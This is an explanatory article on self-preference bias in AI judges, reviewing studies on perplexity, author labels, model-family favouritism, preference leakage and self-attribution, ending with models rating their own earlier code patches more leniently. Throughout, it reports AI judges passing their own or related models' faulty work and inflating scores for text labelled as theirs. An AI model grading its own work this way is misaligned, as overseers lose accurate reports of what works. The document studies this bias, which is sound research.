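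On the programming problems, the ratio was 1.88 for code that the judges recognised as their own and 0.72 for code that they didn't. The judges were therefore lenient with their own faulty programs when they recognised them, and stricter than usual when they did not. This is the direction the recognition hypothesis predicts, and running the code provides a reference verdict, which the summaries lack. GPT-5, the judge with by far the highest ratio on these problems, was not among the nine.

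The judge's opinion of the code could account for at least part of this gap. A judge that misses a bug may pass the program and, if it tends to claim good work as its own, may also say it wrote it. A judge that spots the bug will fail the program and may deny writing it for the same reason. The order of the questions doesn't matter, because the same mistaken belief would affect both answers.

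## Testing whether familiar wording explains the preference

A judge could favour its own text without recognising it if it rewards text it finds predictable and finds its own text predictable. Researchers can test this familiarity account by comparing texts that are equally predictable to the judge. If the account is right, the judge should treat them alike, whoever wrote them.

### Measuring how predictable a text is

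The usual measure is perplexity. A researcher feeds a finished text to a model and records the probability that the model gave to each token just before it appeared. If the text has N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N)

Suppose a text has three tokens and the judge gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The average of their natural logarithms is about −1.39, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the judge was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.04 and 0.05, the perplexity would be 10. Because perplexity is based on an average, it doesn't penalise longer texts the way a sum of log-probabilities does.

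A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model because the model sampled it from the same probabilities that are used to calculate perplexity. For example, a judge might give "large" a probability of 0.8 and "big" 0.2 at some point in a sentence, while another model gives the reverse. The judge's own text uses "large" there 80% of the time, so its perplexity for the judge at that point is about 1.65. The other model's text uses "big" 80% of the time, so its perplexity for the judge is about 3.8.

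Another model's text can be more predictable to a judge than the judge's own. For example, if a third model always wrote "large", its text would have a perplexity of 1.25 for this judge, lower than that of the judge's own text. Such cases make it possible to test the effect of predictability separately from that of authorship.

### Comparing judges with human voters

The main evidence for this account comes from *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025). The study used 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, each with a user's question, answers from two models and a human verdict on which was better. Eight of the models in the dataset served as judges: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and six small open models from 2023, including Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B. Each judge saw the answers in both orders, and the researchers averaged its confidence across the two orders.

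They first measured self-preference bias, using a definition from research on fair classifiers:

bias = agreement with people when they preferred the judge's answer − agreement with people when they preferred the other answer

GPT-4 agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs (94.5%) where they preferred its answer, but in only 118 of the 278 pairs (42.5%) where they preferred the other model's. The difference of 0.52 is the largest among the eight judges. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B also showed a clear bias. The other judges' differences were closer to zero, and three of these judges slightly underrated their own answers.

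This measure avoids a problem with subtracting accuracy from confidence. A judge that votes at random agrees with people half the time in both groups, so its bias is zero however good or bad its own answers are. But the measure is sensitive to careless human votes. Suppose a flawless judge's answers are truly better in 900 of 1,000 pairs, and people pick the worse answer 5% of the time. People would then record 140 losses for the judge, 45 of which should have been wins. The judge agrees with 95 of those 140 verdicts (68%) and with 99% of its recorded wins, so it gets a bias of about 0.32 without making a mistake. GPT-4 won 88% of its pairs, so human errors could also account for some of its measured bias of 0.52.

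Wataoka and colleagues tested familiarity by calculating each answer's perplexity for the judge and grouping the pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity. In each group, they compared how often the judge chose an answer with how often people did. Four of the six open judges favoured the more predictable (lower-perplexity) answer more strongly than people did.

Wataoka and colleagues then split the pairs into those that included the judge's own answer and those that didn't. At the same difference in perplexity, these four judges were about as likely to choose another model's answer as their own. All six judges also assigned lower perplexity to their own answers on average. They conclude that the bias is essentially a preference for low perplexity, and that judges favour their own text because it is familiar.

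Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so their test leaves out GPT-4, the judge with by far the largest bias. Of the four judges that fit the familiarity explanation, only Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B had shown much self-preference. The researchers added newer judges from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 series, and these also favoured predictable text more than people did. But the dataset had no human votes on those models' own answers, so the extra test confirms the general preference for predictable text without showing that it causes self-preference.

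A judge may reward predictable text because it understands the subject better. Wataoka and colleagues point out that training lowers a model's perplexity on the text it learns from, so high perplexity may indicate a subject the model has rarely seen in training and doesn't fully understand. If so, part of the preference comes from the judge's difficulty with unfamiliar material, which is similar to its difficulty with hard questions.

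### Comparing texts that are equally predictable

Pombal and colleagues tested this explanation on the three benchmarks they had used to count false passes. For each of nine open judges, they sorted the outputs of all 12 models into quarters by perplexity, then recalculated the ratio of false passes within each quarter. If familiarity fully explained the bias, the ratio would fall to 1.

Only the most predictable quarter gives a usable answer, because a judge's own outputs rarely fall anywhere else. In the third quarter of the programming results, for instance, the ratio is 17.63 with a margin of error from 0 to 44. In the most predictable quarter, the ratios were:

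| Benchmark | Ratio | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 0.94 | 0.89 to 1.03 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.06 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1.48 | 1.10 to 2.61 |

Pombal and colleagues read these results as evidence against the hypothesis that controlling for perplexity removes self-preference. Their reading holds for code, where judges were still about one and a half times as likely to overlook their own failures. But no self-preference remained on IFEval, as the familiarity account predicts, and very little remained on HealthBench.

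Even the programming result doesn't fully rule out familiarity as an explanation. The band being compared covers a quarter of all outputs, and a judge's own code may cluster at its most predictable end. If the judge's own programs have perplexities around 1.1 and the others in the band are around 1.3, the comparison has reduced the difference in familiarity but not removed it. Perplexity is also averaged over a whole program, while a bug may be in a single line, so two programs with the same perplexity can differ considerably in how natural the faulty line looks to the judge.

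Length mattered more than perplexity in the programming results. Pombal and colleagues grouped the judges' own programs by length, this time with all 12 judges, and the ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter and 5.32 for the longest. On HealthBench the ratio rose only from 0.96 to 1.10, and IFEval showed no steady trend. Pombal and colleagues suggest that longer outputs are harder to evaluate. It isn't clear why that would make a judge more lenient with its own long programs than with other models', unless its own are also harder to fault.

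### The same answer in another language

Answers by different authors may also differ in quality. Translating an answer changes how predictable it is but leaves its content nearly the same, so it comes closer to a controlled test. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026; a different team from *Cognitive Surgery*) used 11,478 multiple-choice exam questions that professional translators had put into 14 languages. Seven judges each saw a question with one right and one wrong answer and were prompted to pick the better one, disregarding the language.

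For questions in English, most judges favored an English answer over one in another language. The judges differed on questions in other languages. Aya-Expanse-32B almost always favored the English answer, while M-Prometheus-14B almost always favored the answer in the question's language.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues tested whether this was just a preference for low perplexity. An exam answer can have high perplexity merely because the judge would have phrased it differently. To remove that effect, the researchers first had the judge answer each question freely. GPT-4.1 then fitted the content of each exam answer into the judge's phrasing, and the researchers calculated perplexity for that content alone.

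For M-Prometheus-14B, an open model built for judging in many languages, the correlation between the difference in perplexity and the judge's preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4. Squaring those figures gives the share of the variation that perplexity accounts for, roughly 9% to 16%. The researchers then compared two regressions, one with perplexity alone and one that also included the language:

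preference = constant + a × difference in log perplexity + effect of the language

The predictions improved when they used the answer's language as well as its perplexity. Adding the language helped most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese. A judge may therefore mark down a Yoruba answer for reasons that its perplexity doesn't capture.

These figures probably understate the role of familiarity. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their perplexity measurements contain noise, which weakens the correlation and makes language seem to explain more of the preference than it does. Perplexity is also hard to compare across languages. Models tend to split words from rarer languages into more tokens, and the later tokens in a word are often easy to guess from the first, so an unfamiliar text can still have a modest perplexity per token.

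None of the answers came from the judges themselves, so the study can't show how much of self-preference is due to familiarity, but it weakens the broader claim that a judge's preferences largely follow perplexity.

### Relatives and students of the judge

If favouritism depended on a judge recognising itself, a related model's work should gain nothing from it. Related models usually share training data and methods, so the familiarity account predicts that a judge will favour their work too, though perhaps less than its own. Pombal and colleagues calculated the ratio of false passes for relatives' code as well as for the judge's own. These are some of their results on the programming problems, leaving out GPT-5, whose reported figures for its relative are hard to reconcile:

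| Judge | Own code | Relatives' code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B | 5.97 | 8.95 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.21 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.71 | 1.70 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 1.04 |

Judges that favoured themselves generally also favoured other models from their own family. Claude Haiku was as lenient with Claude Sonnet's faulty code as with its own, and GPT-oss-120B was more lenient with GPT-5's faulty code than with its own. However, Claude Sonnet and GPT-5 write better code than the models that judged them, and bugs from stronger coding models are harder to spot, so these two ratios would be high even without a family preference.

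Awuni and colleagues give a better estimate because they corrected for the quality of each family's answers. Their judges favoured answers from their own model family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. They also recorded how predictable each answer was to the judge. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the others, which correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4. Judges therefore typically gave each token about twice the probability when the answer came from their own family.

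A regression predicting how much support a judge gives an answer was used to measure how much of the family preference goes along with predictability. With controls for quality, style and length, the coefficient for an answer from the judge's own model family was 0.299, which raises that answer's expected support from 50% to about 57% in an otherwise even contest. Adding the difference in predictability between the two answers reduced the coefficient by 61%, to 0.116, which corresponds to expected support of about 53%. The remaining family effect was still statistically significant.

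Two other checks make a simpler explanation less likely. On the answers that human annotators had also compared, controlling for the human verdict barely changed the family effect (0.370 before and 0.382 after). A general measure of how similar two models' texts are in meaning and style didn't predict support, though it would miss features such as headings, lists and hedging.

The 61% figure is not the share of family preference that familiarity causes, as Awuni and colleagues warn. Adding a variable to this kind of regression can change the coefficients even if that variable doesn't affect the others. Predictability and high ratings could also share a cause. Suppose Qwen models learn in training that a good answer begins with a short definition. Such openings will then be predictable to a Qwen judge, which will also rate them highly. Adjusting for predictability would remove some of the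 effect of that standard, even though predictability itself had not affected the ratings. The researchers also measured only the first 400 characters of each answer. They write that a direct test would change how predictable an answer is while holding its quality fixed.

Models with different family names can still be related, because developers often train one model on text written by another, which may come from a different company. Pombal and colleagues cite *Preference Leakage* (2025) by Dawei Li and colleagues, which found that judges can favour models trained on data the judges generated. Li's team treats this as a form of contamination, because the trained model's score partly reflects which model wrote its training data. This is a problem for anyone who uses the same model to write training data and to grade the result.

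Preference leakage fits the familiarity account, since a student model picks up its teacher's phrasing. But the student may also pick up the teacher's criteria for a good answer, so leakage can't show which one the judge favours. Leakage also complicates studies that compare judges with "unrelated" models. Pombal and colleagues note that most models are probably related to some degree, through shared data or teacher-student training, and that there is no agreed way to measure how closely. A judge may therefore favour some of the models in its comparison group, which would make its self-preference look smaller.

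### How certain a model is while reading its own text

Perplexity measures how well a model predicted the tokens it has read. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) used a related measure, entropy, for the model's uncertainty about the next token. They calculated it over all possible tokens, rather than the two options in a vote, and reported it in nats. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.69 nats.

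Five chat models with between 27 and 72 billion parameters answered the same 20 prompts, and each was then given all five models' answers. Each model predicted the wording of its own answers with the most certainty. Because this was true of all five, the result can't be explained simply by one model writing text that is easy for every model to predict.

The gap grows with model size. Models of about 2 billion parameters were no more certain about their own text than about other models' text, while those of about 70 billion were more certain about their own by 0.1 to 0.4 nats. Similarly, among Qwen2.5 judges, the self-preference that remained after the matched-answer control was larger in bigger models, though the two trends may not be connected.

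The gap also depends on training and on where the text appears. Llama-3.1-70B had a clear advantage on its own text only after it was trained as a chat assistant. OLMo-3 32B is an open model whose developers released versions from each stage of training. After the first round of assistant training, it had an advantage only when the text appeared in the assistant's turn. When the text appeared in a user's message, where judges usually find the texts they grade, that version was less certain about its own text than about other models' text. Later training on preferences between answers extended the advantage to the user's message.

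Part of the explanation is that predictable text makes a model more certain about what follows. Asvin G. and Lindsey added a single token to a fixed context and varied how likely that token was. Unexpected tokens raised the entropy of the next prediction, and expected ones lowered it. They also found patterns inside Llama-3.1-70B that tracked how surprising the latest token was. Pushing the model's internal state towards high surprise raised its uncertainty, and the opposite push lowered it.

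Asvin G. and Lindsey describe the lower uncertainty as implicit recognition of the model's own text. Familiarity could explain the same measurements without any reference to a self, because predictable text produces low surprise whoever wrote it. Low surprise might raise a judge's opinion of a text and, separately, make the judge more likely to claim the text as its own. Recognition and self-preference would then rise together from one text to the next, as they did in the study by Panickssery's team, even though neither caused the other.

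But explicit reports of authorship seem to depend on more than familiar wording. When Asvin G. and Lindsey inserted opening words into Llama-3.1-70B's reply, the model could often report afterwards that the opening wasn't its own. They could reverse this report by altering what the model had stored while reading the user's question. Applying only the part of the alteration that overlapped with the patterns for surprise and entropy didn't change the report, while applying only the rest reproduced the full effect. They also cite a study by Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery (2025), in which perplexity poorly predicted whether Llama-3-8B would claim a text as its own.

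A judge could therefore fail a recognition test, as most models do when shown a single text, and still respond to how predictable its own text is. The models didn't grade anything in these experiments, so the results show that the signal exists, but not that it affects verdicts.

### When judge and author share standards

A judge may prefer answers written by itself or a closely related model because they meet its criteria for a good answer, and those same criteria probably shaped the writing. This explanation concerns an answer's content and approach to the task, so it could apply even if the wording were unfamiliar.

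In an example from Wataoka and colleagues, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings and then listed ten things, while GPT-3.5 went straight to its list. Neither list was wrong. The human voter and GPT-3.5 both preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own. The researchers suggest that an advanced model may choose between two good answers by how closely each follows its own policies, such as stating its limits before answering. This mechanism differs from low perplexity, but they propose it for GPT-4, the one strongly biased judge whose perplexities they couldn't measure.

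A judge and a writer can also share beliefs about the right answer. A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum post about the study by Panickssery and colleagues suggested that a judge implicitly answers the question itself and compares the result. Suppose a model answers a debatable question with A 80% of the time and with B otherwise. Two independent runs of it will agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. If another model answers A only 40% of the time, the two models will agree 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44% of the time. If the first model judged by comparing answers, it would accept its own far more often than the other model's, even if wording and authorship had no effect on its judgment.

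Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that judges favour models that behave similarly to them. According to The Decoder, their similarity measure, CAPA, compares two models' errors and adjusts for chance. The adjustment matters because two models that are each right on 90% of questions will both be right on about 81% even if their errors are unrelated. Similar errors are better evidence of similar thinking than similar successes. But models that make similar errors may also phrase their answers similarly, so the finding doesn't rule out familiar wording as the reason for the preference.

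Roytburg and colleagues matched the wrong answers, but that doesn't show whether familiar wording explains the preference either. The matched answers still differed in both reasoning and wording, so the preference could also come from the judge's standards for reasoning.

Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, examined shared values rather than shared wording. Garg had models trained to have different characters score the same stories. The scores varied with the judge's character, so what a model has learned to value does affect its grading. However, judges only slightly favoured stories written by models with their own character or from their own model family.

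That result also bears on familiarity. Asvin G. and Lindsey had Llama-3.1-70B write under one of eight personas and read under the same or a different one, and it was most certain when the two matched. A shared character therefore probably makes text more predictable as well. Garg's judges could have favoured their own character either for itself or because its text was more predictable, but they hardly favoured it at all. Stories may be a special case, since a judge can value a story that it would never have written.

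Paraphrasing could help to separate a preference for familiar wording from one based on shared standards. Rewriting a judge's answer in unfamiliar words while keeping the content should weaken the first but not the second. Neither explains why GPT-4 changed its preference on XSum after the researchers swapped the authors' names, because the summaries stayed the same.

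## Changing only the stated author

Panickssery and colleagues swapped the authors' names on their summaries, which suggests a more general test. A researcher shows a judge the same text twice, described once as the judge's own work and once as another model's, and compares the scores. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan ran the same kind of test in 2004, as Popov recounts in *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026). They changed only the names on CVs and found that recruiters responded better to some names than to others.

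The test works because everything except the label cancels out. In simplified form,

score = quality as the judge sees it + familiarity of the wording + effect of the label + noise

Suppose a judge gives a text an average score of 5.2 when it is labeled "yours" and 4.8 when it is labeled "another model's". The text is identical, so its quality and wording can't explain the 0.4 gap. The label might act indirectly, for instance by making the judge read a clumsy sentence more charitably, but it would still be the cause. The researcher has to repeat each trial because a judge's scores vary from run to run.

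### Story ideas without any prose

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, by Songeun Chae, Min Kim and colleagues, removes the models' writing altogether. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, received the same pool of 200 one-sentence story constraints describing events, characters, settings or styles. Each model picked the 20 it considered most useful for a single story and did this 30 times, producing 300 selections in total. No model wrote a story, so a selection couldn't carry its model's phrasing.

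The models still chose different constraints. Two random selections of 20 constraints would share two on average, but two selections by GPT-5.5 typically shared 11 or 12. A simple classifier that compared each selection with the most similar ones identified the right model 50.7% of the time, against 10% for guessing. A judge could therefore favour its own selections even without differences in style.

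In the blind part of the study, all ten models scored all 300 selections three times each, on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated originality, coherence, "tellability" (whether the story has a point worth telling) and "dimensionality" (how much the constraints depend on one another). Seven of the ten scored their own selections higher on average than other models' selections. The gaps ranged from +1.09 points for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for Qwen3.6-35B.

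These raw gaps include deserved praise, so Chae and colleagues fitted a regression that controlled for each judge's severity, the general quality of each model's selections and the quality of the particular selection. With all ten judges, the remaining bonus for a judge's own selections was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had barely varied their scores. In every category, at least 81% of those two models' ratings fell on two adjacent numbers.

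A judge that gives every selection the same score can look biased without favouring anyone. Suppose the other judges give its selections 3 and all other selections 4, while it gives every selection 5.5. The regression predicts that it will score its own selections one point lower than the rest, so the missing one-point gap counts as self-preference.

Dropping two judges could also look like a way to get the desired result, so the researchers reran the analysis with all ten and let the bonus differ between judges. The average was again 0.18, now with an error range of −0.08 to 0.44. That is not statistically significant, but the range includes quite a large bias. So the blind result shows no average bias among eight particular judges, but it is weaker evidence about judges in general.

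### The same selection under two labels

For the labelled part, Chae and colleagues paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally when blind, one its own and one another model's. Each judge had 40 such pairs. It then scored the selections one at a time, with an opening line that attributed the selection either to the judge itself ("your own selection") or to "another language model". Every selection appeared under both labels, so half of the labels were false. These are the average scores:

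| Actual author | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Changing the stated author shifted the average score by about 0.43 points regardless of who had made the selection, while changing the actual author shifted it by 0.01 or 0.02. The stated author had the largest effect on scores for dimensionality (+0.57) and originality (+0.53), and the smallest on coherence (+0.29), which depends on whether the constraints contradict one another.

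The near-zero effect of true authorship follows largely from the design. Chae and colleagues matched the pairs on the judge's own blind scores. If a judge had overrated its own selections by half a point, the matching would have paired them with better selections by other models and hidden the bias. They therefore treat this figure as a check that the matching worked, and it adds no evidence beyond the blind result.

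Comparing the labelled scores with the blind ones shows whether a judge was generous to "its own" work or harsh on "another model's":

| Judge | Change under "your own" | Change under "another model" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
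| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

All ten judges scored selections higher under the "own" label than under the "another model" label. Six both raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "another model" label. For Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, only the increase was reliable, and for GPT-5.5, only the decrease. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels. Averaged over the ten judges, the "own" label added 0.15 points and the "another model" label took off 0.28, so about two-thirds of the effect comes from lower scores for work attributed to another model.

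Story constraints are unusual to grade, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 90 full-length research proposals. Each of the ten models wrote three proposals on each of three topics, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which wasn't one of the judges, rewrote them all in a similar style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21. It lowered feasibility by 0.12 and had no clear effect on expected effectiveness.

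The overall shift is about 2% of the available range, compared with 7% for the story constraints. The drop in feasibility means the label doesn't simply make a judge more generous. Perhaps a proposal that seems more novel also seems harder to carry out, but the experiment didn't test this.

### How reputation can look like self-preference

Chae and colleagues avoided model names because a name carries a reputation. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had used real ones. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a short blog post for ten titles, then picked the best of the three posts for each title. They judged the posts without names, with the true names, and with two sets of false names. The table shows how often each judge picked its own post. A judge with no preference would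 pick its own a third of the time.

| Judge | No names | Its own name | A rival's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7% | 60.0% | 18.5% ("Gemini") |
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 44.7% | 25.8% ("Gemini") |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.3% | 11.3% | 51.4% ("Claude") |

Claude picked posts more often when they carried its name, which alone would suggest that it favours work it believes to be its own. But Gemini picked its own posts far more often when they carried Claude's name. Both rows can be explained more simply if the name "Claude" helped a post and the name "Gemini" hurt it, whichever model was judging.

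Adding the true names raised Claude's votes for its own posts by 13.3 points, but it also raised GPT-4o's votes for Claude's posts by 11 points, which self-preference can't explain. Only about 2 points are specific to Claude as a judge and could reflect self-preference, which is very little for an experiment with ten titles. Claude also picked its own posts 54.2% of the time when they were labelled "ChatGPT", more often than when no names were shown.

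Under the first set of false names used by Saraf and colleagues, Gemini and Claude both gave most of their votes to posts labelled with a rival's name. Gemini gave 51.4% of its votes to posts labelled "Claude", and Claude gave 54.2% to posts labelled "ChatGPT". These figures don't support the paper's claim that judges in this condition consistently favoured posts they believed to be their own.

### Telling a model that it is someone else

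A model's name can only act as a label for "self" if the model knows its own name. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, discovered by accident that models don't always know theirs. They adapted a word-association task from psychology. A model sees a list of good words, such as "love" and "peace", and bad words, such as "hate" and "war", and writes either its own name or a rival's after each. The score is the share of words where the model puts its own name after a good word or the rival's after a bad one. If there are eight words of each kind and the model gives itself seven good ones and one bad one, it scores 14/16, or 0.875. An even split gives 0.5.

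On the companies' public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 0.87 and 0.98. But when the researchers ran GPT-4o through OpenAI's developer interface, it scored 0.51 against Claude and 0.53 against Gemini, which is no preference. The website adds a system prompt (background instructions) that begins by identifying the model as ChatGPT, and the developer interface doesn't. Without that line, when the researchers asked GPT-4o which version of Claude it was, it usually said it was based on Claude 2.0.

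They then supplied the missing line themselves, either truthfully or with a rival's name. A score near 0 means that the model gave the good words to the rival:

| Model | Preference measured | Told its true name | Told it was the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT over Gemini | 0.943 | 0.002 |
| GPT-4o | GPT over Claude | 0.912 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini over GPT | 0.989 | 0.556 |
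| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini over Claude | 0.895 | 0.118 |

The preference mostly followed the name in the prompt. Reputation can't fully explain this, because it also happened with an invented model. When Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was "Kingo", made by "Ramp AI", it gave nearly all the good words to Kingo.

The researchers also tested whether mentioning a name is enough to make a model prefer it. If it were, "You are not ChatGPT" should work about as well as "You are ChatGPT". It didn't for GPT-4o, whose preference for "GPT" stayed between 0.42 and 0.50 across three wordings. But Gemini 2.0 Flash still preferred "Gemini" at 0.77 to 0.87 after being told it was not Gemini.

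The models might also have been playing a part. Lehr and colleagues reasoned that a model playing a part would change its behaviour if the part included being "neutral and unbiased". Adding those words lowered GPT-4o's score only from 0.943 to 0.835 and left Gemini's almost unchanged. I don't find this decisive

The task still required a name after every word and prohibited random answers. A request for neutrality also doesn't cancel the assigned identity.

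Pairing words with names is very different from grading, so Lehr and colleagues also asked the models to rate job candidates, security software and a medical chatbot, each linked to one model or its rival. When GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it gave the chatbot a safety score of 4.77 out of 7 if GPT powered it and 4.61 if Gemini did. When told it was Gemini, it gave scores of 4.57 and 5.12, respectively. In 20 of 24 such comparisons, the models significantly favoured the option linked to their assigned identity, usually by less than a quarter of a point.

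None of these experiments had a model grade its own output, and word associations seem to be a poor guide to how it would grade it. Gemini 2.5 Flash strongly paired its own name with good words, yet in the study by Saraf and colleagues, a blog post lost most of its votes when it carried Gemini's name.

Anthropic ran a test closer to real grading and reported it in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Claude models scored how safely an agent had behaved in a set of transcripts, after a prompt that attributed the transcripts either to Claude or to another leading model. A weaker model that was not one of the graders had produced every transcript. Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient when told that Claude was the author, especially if the system prompt reminded it that it was Claude. The difference was under 0.2 points out of 10 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and under 0.1 and not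 statistically significant for an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

### Small averages can hide large effects

Popov's experiment, from late October 2026, used GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon as judges. They scored the writing in four documents that Popov had written without AI. Only the filename changed between versions, for example from "Document_from_Claude" to "Document_from_Gemini". Each judge scored each version 152 times, on a scale from 0 to 10.

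On average, Gemini scored a document 0.05 points higher under its own name than under a rival's, while GPT scored it 0.04 lower and Claude 0.10 lower. Claude's average combines much larger effects in opposite directions. Claude scored an answer to an economics exam question 0.75 points higher under its own name, but a book excerpt 0.56 lower and an article about chess 0.49 lower. With only four documents, the average depends heavily on which ones Popov chose.

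Even with the same judge and text, the label's effect may also depend on how it reaches the judge. In a small follow-up with the exam answer, Popov had Claude open the document as a file instead of reading it in the prompt. Claude's name had raised the score from 3.56 to 4.25 in the prompt, but it lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49 in the file.

### Why a label might change a score

Models may have learned from human writing how people rate their own work. Psychologists have found that people tend to see themselves favorably. Lehr and colleagues describe their results as mimicry of this habit, but stress that the results don't imply sentience. On this view, telling a model "you wrote this" prompts it to rate the text as a person would rate their own work.

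The judge may also be keeping its scores consistent with a cue in the prompt. Chae and colleagues used a label to tell the judge that it had selected the constraints earlier and had considered them the most useful, so a low score would contradict that choice. Telling the judge that it had picked the constraints at random would remove the contradiction, and any remaining effect would need another explanation.

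A third possibility is that the judge treats the label as evidence of quality. Suppose the text alone suggests a score of 4.5, with some uncertainty, and the judge's prior is 5 for its own work and 4 for an unknown model's. If it averages the prior with 4.5, it will give 4.75 when the text is labeled as its own and 4.25 when it is labeled as another model's. Reputation can therefore affect the score even when the prompt names no model, because a judge can have priors about itself and about "another language model". A label such as "a model as capable as you" would help test this.

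Judges respond to labels that don't identify a specific author. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people and 13 AI models chose between passages by how well they matched a literary style. Swapping the labels "human" and "AI" shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points towards the passage labelled human, and shifted the models' choices by more. The models still favoured the human label when the alternative was "an award-winning AI". If they had been favouring their own kind, they should have preferred the passages labelled as AI.

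### What labels leave out

In most grading, the judge isn't told who wrote the text, so a label effect matters there only if the judge can identify the author without a label. Chae and colleagues suggest that their blind selections gave too weak a signal of who had made them, and that the labels supplied this information, but they didn't ask the judges to identify their own selections.

In a second experiment by Popov, models from the three judges' families wrote 90 texts, and the same judges scored them with and without names. Without names, GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than its general strictness and the other judges' scores would predict. By the same measure, Gemini 4 Argon scored its family's texts 0.55 points higher, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its family's texts 0.28 points lower. Putting the judge's own name on those texts instead of a rival's added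 only 0.02 points for GPT and 0.16 for Gemini, and had no significant effect for Claude.

For GPT and Gemini, then, the text made more difference than the stated author. The judges could have been responding to familiar wording, to their own standards of good writing or to an author they recognised. Popov had no reference verdict to show whether the extra points were deserved. Chae and colleagues' selections contained none of the models' own wording, which may be why the blind preference disappeared there.

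## Judging work from earlier in the same conversation

A judge can also infer who wrote a text from the layout of the conversation. A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as coming from the user or from the assistant, which is the model itself. In most experiments on self-preference, the text under review is in the user's turn of a new conversation. But when a programmer asks an assistant for a patch (a change to a program) and then asks whether the patch is any good, the patch is in the assistant's turn, which implies that the model wrote it even if it isn't labeled as the model's work.

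Khullar and colleagues call it self-attribution bias when a model rates an action as more correct or less risky because the conversation presents it as the model's own earlier work. The action itself stays the same, as in the experiments with author labels.

### The same patch in different places

Ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rated patches under three conditions. In the fresh condition, the patch appears in the user's turn of a new conversation. In the same-turn condition, the model writes the patch and rates it within a single reply. In the previous-turn condition, the patch appears as an earlier reply from the model, and the user then asks for a rating.

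They also varied who had actually written the work, which separates the effect of authorship from the effect of the layout. A researcher can paste any text into an assistant turn, so a model can see another model's patch there as if it were its own.

To measure accuracy, the researchers used SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from GitHub projects, and kept issues that a weaker Llama model had failed to solve. The models wrote patches and rated how correct they were. A patch counted as working if it passed the project's own tests. The researchers then calculated the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting half. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that guesses scores 0.5.

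The AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, which means the ratings would put about 1 in 100 pairs of a passing and a failing patch in the wrong order. It was 0.89 in the same turn (about 11 in 100 pairs) and 0.92 in a later turn (about 8 in 100).

The AUROC fell because ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones. Adding two points to every rating would have left the order of the patches, and so the AUROC, unchanged. The scale may partly explain the uneven rise, since a patch rated 9 can gain only one point and a patch rated 4 can gain six. Whatever the cause, the ratings become less useful for catching bad patches.

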